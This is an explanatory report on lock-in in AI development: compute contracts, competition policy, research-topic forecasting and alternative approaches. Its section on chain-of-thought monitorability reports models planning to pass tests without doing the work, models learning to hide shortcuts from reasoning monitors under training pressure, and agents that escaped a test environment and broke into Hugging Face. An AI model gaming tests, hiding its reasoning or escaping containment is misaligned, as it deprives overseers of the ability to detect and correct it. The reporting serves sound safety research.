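Anthropic's commitments have grown well beyond the project that Epoch AI studied. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a confidential prospectus for Anthropic's planned IPO. The company must spend at least $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31.4 billion with Microsoft over periods of up to ten years, and it must pay the difference if it uses less of Google's or Amazon's compute than promised. It also owed about $161 billion on equipment leases connected with Broadcom. AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can end any of the three cloud contracts if the supplier seriously breaches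 it and doesn't fix the breach.

Anthropic's own customers have made far smaller commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, compared with annualized revenue of about $46 billion in mid-2026. Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing quickly, which gives it a strong reason to concentrate on products that already sell.

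Anthropic still has some room to change course. At least two-thirds of its compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and it could redirect that compute to any approach that runs on the same chips. One of its largest contracts is also easy to leave. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips, but from early 2027 it can withdraw with 90 days' notice.

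Anthropic has less freedom in how it reaches customers. Almost half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales through Google, Amazon and Microsoft's cloud platforms. These companies supply its compute, sell its models, own some of its shares and develop competing models. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies' interests might differ from its own. If it changed its main supplier, it could lose sales as well as hardware.

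### Many competitors, one approach

The leading models were closely matched at the end of 2026. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. By Raschka's calculation in early December, the best model that anyone could download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed ones. Long contracts have not given one company a lead that rivals can't challenge. The close race is weaker evidence about whether a newcomer could enter, because the leading companies signed their contracts early or already owned data centres.

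A market can also have many competitors and little variety. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. He observes that the leading American companies have all concentrated on building ever-larger language models.

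The Rao-Stirling score, which Klinger and colleagues used for research topics, shows the difference. Suppose five firms have equal shares of a market, and their technologies are only 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. There are 20 ordered pairs of firms, and each pair contributes 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, so the score is 0.08. Two firms with equal shares and completely different technologies would score 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The five-firm market would probably have lower prices, and customers could easily replace a firm that failed. But if the shared technology reached a limit, all five firms would be affected at once.

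The leading developers differ in their chips, safety rules and training data, and Chinese developers have adopted linear attention in some of their largest models. This variety is useful to customers and could help developers find a better layer or training method, but it offers very little protection if large neural networks fail as an approach.

More competition would not necessarily produce more approaches to AI. Corrigan cites research suggesting that competition encourages innovation up to a point, after which it leaves firms with too little profit to pay for risky projects. Established firms tend to improve what they already sell, while smaller ones have more reason to try something different.

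Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, shows how a monopoly can pay for new ideas but also limit their use. AT&T's monopoly profits gave its scientists unusual freedom, and their work led to the semiconductor and the solar cell. But the company kept its answering machine off the market for fear of harming its telephone business. After a 1956 legal settlement with the government made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents without charge, follow-on inventions outside telecommunications rose by about 15 percent, many of them from small and medium-sized companies.

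### What competition policy could change

Corrigan proposes requiring cloud providers to make their services work together and banning egress fees and restrictive contract terms. These rules would make it easier to change supplier, which should lower prices for small developers. They would do little to help developers trying an unusual approach if every cloud offered the same kinds of chip. A ban on restrictive terms could also go too far if it covered minimum spending commitments, because lenders relied on Anthropic's promise to keep paying when they financed its hardware.

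A bolder proposal is to separate the large companies' cloud businesses from the rest of their operations. Google, for example, would have to rent compute on the same terms as Anthropic, and the separated cloud business would no longer have a reason to favour Gemini. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, has also argued for separating parts of the AI supply chain. Corrigan acknowledges that antitrust cases can take so long that the damage may be irreparable by the time a judge decides. Separation could also weaken the link between Google's chip designers and its AI researchers, a link that helped make TPUs the strongest alternative to Nvidia's GPUs.

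The government could instead run its own cloud, so that developers could refuse a hyperscaler's terms. A public cloud could rent GPUs for short periods to startups like those that had to wait in 2023. Matching the private clouds would be expensive, but a trial of a new approach needs only a small fraction of their capacity. Corrigan also considers whether cloud computing is a natural monopoly, a market that one large firm can serve most cheaply. If it is, helping new private providers start might achieve little, because the market could become concentrated again. He thinks the growth of Oracle and CoreWeave is evidence against this view, but by late 2026 both had to pay much more to borrow than Amazon or Microsoft.

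Corrigan's proposal to fund research into smaller models and other approaches, and to require researchers to publish the results, most directly addresses technological lock-in. A method that needed a hundredth of the compute would let a university or a small company run a convincing trial without a long contract or a supplier's guarantee. The largest developers could use the published method too, and with more compute they might benefit from it most. That would preserve their lead, but they would have adopted an approach they might never have paid to develop.

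## Reasoning in readable words: a design choice that may be hard to reverse

A design choice can become hard to reverse even without a long contract or a new building. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people can read this text, called the chain of thought, to learn what a model is doing. Developers could make models cheaper and more capable by moving more of the reasoning into internal lists of numbers, which nobody can read directly. If one leading developer did this successfully, its rivals might follow, and all of them might later find it expensive to go back.

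### Why models write their reasoning down

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves through the stack in only one direction. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A model with L layers that writes n tokens can therefore carry out at most about L × n steps in a row. For a problem that takes 5,000 steps in a row, a model with 100 layers needs to write at least 50 tokens.

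Models have to write something when a task is hard, and people can understand it because models learn from human text and so tend to use words with their usual meanings. Developers of reasoning models also usually reward only the final answer, which gives a model little incentive to make its reasoning look good. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but Korbak and colleagues consider this less dependable because the model could solve them without doing so.

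Readable reasoning has already been useful. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a 2025 OpenAI study in which a model wrote openly in its reasoning that it planned to pass programming tests without doing the work. A second model detected the plan by reading that reasoning. Researchers also read the reasoning to find faulty tests, or to see whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

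### Reasoning in numbers

Written words carry little information compared with a model's internal state. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits. An internal state made up of a list of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each could hold 128,000 bits, although much of that may not be useful. Some experimental models therefore feed the list back in instead of a token. Another design, called recurrent depth, runs the list through some of the same layers more than once before the model writes each token.

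Recurrent depth also saves memory. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* gives the example of a model that runs 100 layers twice. It might reason nearly as well as a model with 200 layers and would do about as much arithmetic, but it would store only half as many weights.

In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the example above, doubling the depth would reduce the minimum from 50 tokens to 25, so the model would still have to write. A later model that used its layers twenty times would need only three tokens. Developers could reach that depth through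 a series of modest increases, and it would be hard to say which one was the turning point.

Models can already do some reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* describes questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (radon, because he died at 86). Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, had to answer immediately and got 60 percent of questions combining two facts right, and 34 percent of those combining three. Understanding AI cites a test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model had a 50 percent chance of completing a task, Astra's chance would be about 90 percent.

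Architecture is only part of the explanation. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models also get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI measures this control by giving models instructions such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time when its reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

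Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable, though they call the measures of both imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that, in separate trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitoring. Developers may therefore lose some readability whatever architecture they choose, but architecture is the factor they can most easily decide in advance.

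### How a switch could spread

Suppose it costs 100 to answer a batch of requests with written reasoning and 70 with mostly internal reasoning, and customers pay 110. The first developer to switch could cut its price to 95 and still raise its profit from 10 to 25. At that price, a rival that kept written reasoning would lose 5 on every batch. It would have a strong reason to switch too, even if every developer would have preferred that they all keep their reasoning readable. If competition then pushed the price down to 80, a developer that went back alone would lose 20 on each batch. As with the railway gauges, changing alone would be much less attractive than changing together with everyone else.

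The first switch could also weaken a norm against trading readability for performance. According to Hashim, some researchers object even to a small loss of readability because they want any such trade to be unacceptable for every company.

Returning to readable reasoning would become more expensive as developers adapted their training methods. Developers use the output of existing models to train new ones, so a company whose models had stopped producing readable reasoning would have less of it to train on. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that a new model could partly inherit obscured reasoning if its training starts with examples from a model that reasons this way.

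Products and hardware would add to the cost of returning to readable reasoning. Suppose a model that runs each token through its layers twice needs 200 tokens for an answer, while a readable model with the same number of layers runs each token through once but needs 1,000 tokens. The answers take 400 and 1,000 passes through the layers. A company that returned to the readable model would therefore need 2.5 times as much compute to serve the same customers, who might have built their own software around quick, cheap answers. If internal reasoning had also made the model better at difficult tasks, the company would lose that improvement too.

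A return to readable reasoning would probably still be possible, because both kinds of model run on GPUs and developers replace their leading models often. MiniMax went back to full attention within a year of releasing its hybrid model. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes less, although the smaller model needs more compute. The main obstacles for a single developer would probably be higher running costs and lost sales rather than unusable equipment. An agreement among the leading developers could remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but readable reasoning would still need more compute.

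### A training accident at Google

Training can also make reasoning less informative without any change of architecture. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The penalty also discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts.

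*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent during training. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common. If shortcuts increased by that much, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was behaving better.

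In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the penalized run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

OpenAI had seen the same pattern in its 2025 study, when it deliberately penalised a model for bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to hide them and kept taking shortcuts. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic repeatedly made a mistake similar to Google's. Developers can easily prevent such accidents by keeping the reasoning out of whatever calculates the reward, but repairing the damage is harder. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier saved version of the model, which means discarding the training done since then.

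### What researchers asked for and what companies promised

Korbak and Balesni's paper appeared in July 2025 with 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Pachocki and Dragan were both among them. They warned that developers could lose readable reasoning by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, by rewarding or penalising the reasoning directly, through indirect pressure from other parts of training, or by adopting new architectures. They asked developers to:

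- develop good tests of how well people or other models can monitor the reasoning
- publish the results in the reports that accompany new models
- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model, including one with a new architecture

According to the paper, a developer might reasonably accept a model that is slightly harder to monitor if supervising its reasoning made it much safer. The paper asks companies to find out what they would be giving up before they commit, which is similar to the argument for option value.

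Testing has become easier since then. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using an ordinary language model to score whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. OpenAI began publishing a score for control over reasoning with GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In its report on Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that monitorability had fallen substantially, but it released the model anyway. The company has therefore met the request to publish results, but it is less clear how much those results affect its decisions.

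By then Korbak and Balesni were working at OpenAI, which dismissed them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The three published a letter asking leading developers not to reduce monitorability further while they rely on it for safety. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for raising this issue. OpenAI denies this and says all three mishandled sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but the statement set no limit on what OpenAI may build.

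Google's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company avoids training directly against its monitors and encourages the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic does not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk report, so keeping reasoning readable was not a top priority for the company.

The broadest agreement is the White House accord that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions no requirement to keep reasoning readable. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies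 agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards could still cover readable reasoning.

In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to work against its developers. The assessment could show how much protection the written reasoning still provides, but it does not oblige OpenAI to keep the reasoning readable.

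### Is written reasoning worth preserving?

Written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In a 2026 paper, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful under other measures.

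*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models settle on an answer and justify it afterwards. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning turned on. Korbak and colleagues point out that tests of faithfulness mostly use simple questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing anything. These tests are therefore weak evidence about long, difficult tasks, where a model has to write out some of its reasoning.

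Exame reports a more troubling result from Britain's AI Security Institute, which used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have misled the monitor, or the two related models may share blind spots. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they would have missed, so the value of reading it seems to depend on the monitor as well as on the text.

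Other methods of inspection may eventually make written reasoning less important. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that looks for warning patterns in a model's internal activity, then uses other models to review its reasoning and actions. OpenAI tested the system by replaying records of an earlier incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. But it used written reasoning as well as internal activity, so the test doesn't show that OpenAI could monitor its models without written reasoning.

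Understanding AI considers the study of models' internal workings the most promising alternative, but says it has produced few practical ways to supervise models. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. Researchers would then need a way to check the translation without being able to read the original. Until one of these methods works on its own, developers have good reason to keep reasoning readable, because they can still switch to unreadable reasoning later, while a developer that switches now may have to pay heavily to return.

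## Whether turning points can be seen in time: a test on 80,814 papers

Keeping reasoning readable or negotiating a shorter lease is easiest before a turning point, so developers and governments would like to know when one is approaching. The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The social control of technology* (1980) why this is difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what they should change. By the time the effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive.

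Nuclear power roughly followed this pattern, since American utilities had already built dozens of light-water plants by the time the rival reactors had a record to compare. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, connects the two halves of the dilemma by arguing that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into economic life. The same process also makes the technology harder to change.

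### Choices that are cheap to correct

Some later writers use the term "Collingridge dilemma" for only the second half of the dilemma. For example, Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) describes it as the extreme difficulty of putting genies back in their bottles. Collingridge was less fatalistic, and recommended choosing options that are easy to correct instead of relying on better forecasts. With such an option, people would discover a mistake early, lose little in the meantime, and need little time or money to fix it.

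According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge called the expense of correcting a mistake its "control cost". When nobody could estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money would be lost if the decision proved wrong.

A small example shows how this reduces the need for forecasts. A company can put up a specialised building for 80 or a more adaptable one for 90. If the technology changes, converting the specialised building will cost 100 and converting the adaptable one 20. With p as the probability of a change, the adaptable building is cheaper on average if:

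90 + 20p < 80 + 100p, or p > 0.125

A company has enough information to choose even if it can only estimate the probability as between 20 and 60 percent. If its estimates ranged from 5 to 20 percent, it would still need a better forecast. Collingridge's method therefore reduces the need for prediction but doesn't eliminate it.

Collingridge also listed signs that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. An AI campus such as Hyperion has all four, but a model's design has few of them, which fits MiniMax's return to full attention within a year.

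Another of his ideas, the "hedging circle", applies to compute as well as energy. Energy planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they build for a high forecast of demand. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast seems to have been right. AI developers could get into a similar circle if plentiful compute led them to choose methods that need a lot of it, and the resulting demand then justified building the next data center campus.

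Keeping units small for flexibility gives up economies of scale. This drawback may be especially serious in AI, where some faults appear only in large models. A developer that kept every experiment small could correct its mistakes easily but might not discover them. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge did not say how to decide who is affected by a technology or how to give those people influence over it. An early warning would therefore still be useful, even to someone who accepted his advice.

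### How research topics grow

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Rasul Khanbayov and Hasan Kurban (2026) tested whether published papers can provide such a warning. They collected 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025 at five leading conferences on language (ACL), computer vision (CVPR) and machine learning more generally (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A program picked out key phrases, mostly from titles and authors' keywords, and merged some variants of the same term.

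Work on language models grew abruptly. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their key phrases, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from under 4 percent in 2022 to about 19 percent in 2025. Papers on diffusion models rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Papers on reinforcement learning increased every year without a sudden jump, from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. Their share hardly changed because the conferences grew about eightfold.

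Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that major topics tend to stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. This pattern fits their main examples well but is not typical, since only 30 of the 223 topics they checked had tripled within three years.

### The four warning signs

They then asked whether someone could have picked out those 30 topics in advance. A topic received a warning flag if it met four criteria:

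- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its number of papers had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year, so it was neither negligible nor already well established.

Khanbayov and Kurban set these thresholds using only data from 2017 to 2021, then applied them to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. They counted a topic as surging if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022. The test flagged 71 topics, and 19 of them surged, so its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 27 percent. It caught 19 of the 30 topics that surged, a recall of 63 percent. The base rate, the share of all topics that surged, was 13.5 percent.

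For a round 200 topics, the same rates give approximately these numbers:

| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 | 46 | 63 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 127 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Picking 63 topics at random would catch eight or nine surges, so the test does about twice as well as chance. A flagged topic is nearly four times as likely to surge as an unflagged one. But most flags are false alarms. One was for federated learning, a way to train a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. The topic was growing fast in 2022 but peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level, which was too little to count as a surge.

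The true accuracy may be somewhat lower. Khanbayov and Kurban chose their criteria after studying five past surges, so hindsight could have influenced which signs they looked for, though it did not set the thresholds. One of those surges, in a technique for three-dimensional scenes called Gaussian splatting, emerged only in 2024. Their ranking of topics also lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately. If the test also treated them as separate topics, it could count one surge as two successes.

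A threefold rise is also a low threshold in a field growing this fast. The conferences accepted about 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that tripled raised its share of papers by only about a third. A topic that doubled counted as steady, even though its share had fallen.

The rule that a topic must be new is probably the test's most serious weakness for studying lock-in. It made the test miss interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which grew 4.4-fold but was already an established topic. Neural networks would have failed the same rule in 2010, two years before the ImageNet result. The test is therefore poorly suited to detecting the return of an approach that most researchers had abandoned.

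### What a funder or regulator could do with the flags

A funder could use the test to decide which topics to examine first. If an expert review costs $10,000 per topic, reviewing the 63 flagged topics would cost $630,000 and cover 17 future surges, or about $37,000 per surge. Reviewing the other 137 topics would cover ten more, at $137,000 per surge. That could still be worthwhile if missing a surge would have serious consequences.

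A regulator has to be more careful, because writing a new rule for every flagged topic would mean writing rules for 46 topics that never surged. A flag could justify cheaper steps that are easy to reverse, such as asking companies for information, training a few specialists or commissioning a small trial. Collingridge's advice is helpful here because a false alarm matters less when the response is easy to undo.

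Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that researchers could also use the criteria to choose what to work on. If many did so, the flags would be partly self-fulfilling, since a topic's past growth would attract more people to it. This would be another form of increasing returns to adoption, and could draw researchers away from neglected approaches. A funder that wanted to preserve variety might look for capable groups working on topics the test did not flag.

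The criteria flag 126 topics in the 2025 papers as candidates to surge in 2026–2028. If the criteria are as precise as before, about 34 of them will. The fastest-growing candidates include AI agents, world models (which predict how an environment will change), and reasoning, which rose from 47 papers to 216 in a year. State-space models, the family of designs that includes Mamba, rose from 11 papers to 42. Khanbayov and Kurban call the test a screening tool and accept that only future conferences can confirm these forecasts.

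### Why a surge in papers is not lock-in

Conference papers can lag behind what companies are doing. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but most of the growth in papers on reasoning came in 2025. MiniMax released its hybrid model with linear attention before the 2025 conferences. Companies can also keep successful methods secret, so the number of papers on a topic may never surge.

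A topic can also surge while switching away from it remains cheap, as neural networks did in computer vision after 2012. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a white paper from an American computing research body, describes how people hailed symbolic, knowledge-based and statistical AI in turn as the start of a new age, and how newer approaches eventually superseded each one. This history is a good reason not to treat every surge as permanent, but it is weaker evidence about today's approach, because no earlier approach had hundreds of billions of dollars invested in its hardware.

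Lock-in can also deepen without any surge. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the topic "transformer" shows only modest and uneven growth, although nearly every paper on language models depends on a transformer. Once everybody uses a design, authors have less reason to list it as a keyword, so keyword counts can understate its use, and measures of research diversity have the same weakness.

### Indicators closer to lock-in

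Four other indicators would show more directly how hard it is to change course. Outsiders can see parts of some of them:

| Indicator | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Length of contracts and rights to cancel | How soon a developer could redirect its spending | Many total values, but few cancellation terms |
| Share of compute by approach | How large a trial each approach is getting | Designs of downloadable models, but not how the leading companies divide their compute |
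| Reusability of hardware | How much of its investment an owner could recover | Some chip rental prices, and guarantees on a few campuses |
| Cost of switching | What a move to another approach would require | Scattered examples, such as the GPU-hours needed to train a text diffusion model |

Contract length is the easiest to track. Anthropic's prospectus gives the company's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and companies listed in the United States report the lease payments due in each of the next five years. These figures can leave out a lot, as Meta's treatment of its later Hyperion leases shows.

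With complete figures, an analyst could calculate how much of a developer's future spending is uncommitted. For example, a developer might expect to spend 100 a year on compute and have committed 90 of it for next year, 60 for the third year and 20 for the sixth. It could then redirect 10, 40 and 80 in those years. If many developers' contracts ended around the same time, a rival chipmaker would benefit from having a product ready then.

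What those numbers imply about lock-in depends on which alternative a developer wants to try. It could try text diffusion on nearly all the GPUs it has already promised to rent, but spiking networks need other chips, which it could pay for only with uncommitted money. Contract length is therefore a poor measure of lock-in unless we also know what the hardware can run.

Prices for used or rented hardware can be misleading too. CoreWeave got high rents for its older GPUs in a market where most developers wanted the same kind of chip. If those developers all changed approach together, rents might collapse, so prices could look reassuring until shortly before a warning was needed.

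The share of compute that goes to each approach would probably be the most useful addition, because it would show whether any alternative was being tried at a large enough scale to compete. Only the developers have the figures. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, warns that expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies, and that voluntary information-sharing arrangements with the US government will probably prove insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency. Companies would have a commercial reason to withhold a breakdown of their research. A regulator could weaken that reason by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing only industry-wide totals.

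### Monitoring in practice

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested the most advanced AI models since November 2023 and summarised the results in its public *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The evaluations covered more than 30 models, most of them general-purpose language models (techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). These evaluations can show how quickly the dominant approach is improving, but they give little warning that another approach is catching up.

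The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, examined the alternatives in April 2026. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that the institute's security research centre identified 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs, training methods and kinds of hardware. The researchers assessed how each might overcome current weaknesses in performance, reliability, adaptability and originality. They expect progress to come mainly from combining approaches, and warn that heavy optimisation of existing systems may hide the potential of newer ones in the short term. The difficulty of competing with attention's highly tuned software is an example.

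The institute proposed a standing group of specialists from different disciplines to assess AI developments for national security. Such a group could follow an approach for years and update its judgement as results arrived, while a single report soon goes out of date. It could also make good use of a test like Khanbayov and Kurban's, because its members could quickly dismiss many of the false alarms. The institute also recommended secure channels to the leading laboratories, through which the group might learn about work that never appears in papers.

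Two of the institute's other proposals could have opposite effects on lock-in. Shared access to experimental hardware would make it cheaper to try unusual approaches. Faster adoption of AI across the economy could bring large benefits, but would also give more organisations software, staff and contracts built around present systems. Ardi Janjeva, a researcher at the centre, argued that a government that waits to see the effects of a new approach loses its ability to shape them, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. The first half is that effects are hard to predict early on, so a government that acts early would do well to begin with measures it can withdraw.

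In the United States, the Computing Community Consortium (2025) described six directions for AI research, including neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning, and neuromorphic AI, which imitates neurons in hardware. It chose directions that were possible but not necessarily likely. This makes sense for a list meant to counter lock-in, since the most likely directions already attract plenty of attention, but funders must still decide which of the six deserve money.

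### Planning for several futures

Governments can also prepare for change without predicting which approach will succeed. Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 in *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026). The office developed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Its staff took five major uncertainties and imagined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 version has six uncertainties: AI capability, who has access to AI, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

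AI progress slows in two of the scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in two others and accelerates sharply in the fifth. The choice of approach affects the question of capability, though it is not one of the six main uncertainties. In Slow Burn, the limits of current designs help slow progress after 2028, and developers look for new designs. The office assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. It asks officials to test their policies against each one and to work out what they would need to measure to know which was approaching.

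A choice of contract shows how such a test works. Imagine that a health service needs an AI system for ten years. In one future, a rival offers the same service for 5 a year from the fourth year. In the other, a few suppliers dominate, and the price of a one-year contract rises from 10 to 12 in the fourth year. The total costs are:

| Contract | A cheap rival appears | Prices rise |
|---|---|---|
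| Ten years at 8 a year | 80 | 80 |
| One year at a time, starting at 10 | 65 | 114 |
| Ten years at 9 a year, with a right to leave after three | 62 | 90 |

The third contract is the cheapest in one future and only moderately expensive in the other, so officials could reasonably choose it without knowing which future was more likely. But these figures leave out the cost of moving to the rival. If transferring records and retraining staff cost 20, the two flexible contracts would total 85 and 82 in the first future, and the fixed contract would be cheapest in both futures. A right to leave is therefore worth paying for only if moving stays cheap enough for officials to use it.

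Britain's Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its planning. Among other things, it asks whether adopting AI will build national capability or create "platform lock-in". For its tests, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three scenarios in which progress continues or accelerates. That makes sense for studying how advanced AI would put pressure on hospitals, but it leaves out Open Frontier, in which cheap downloadable models compete with the leading companies, and Slow Burn, in which developers need new designs. The department would be most likely to want to change supplier or approach in those two scenarios, so planners who test only against the other three could undervalue the ability to switch.

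## Paying for other approaches: new companies and public programmes

Being able to switch approaches helps little unless somebody has developed an alternative. In 2026 investors put several billion dollars into companies that doubt large language models will be enough, and governments added smaller sums. People at the leading laboratories are also unsure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, as quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* on the news site Transformer. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs.

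Some researchers think this work has to happen elsewhere. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Tworek said such fundamental research was no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI.

### World models

A world model predicts how a scene will change, for instance after a robot pushes a cup. Yann LeCun has proposed a version called JEPA. A model that predicts every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of leaves. JEPA uses one network, f, to turn the present scene x and the later scene y into much shorter lists of numbers. A second network, g, predicts the later list from the earlier one and the action a. Training reduces the error:

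‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

The error would also be zero if f turned every scene into the same list, so developers have to design the training to prevent that. After training, a robot's software can use the model to predict the results of several actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result. A robot using V-JEPA 2, which Meta built while LeCun worked there, moved objects it had not seen before.

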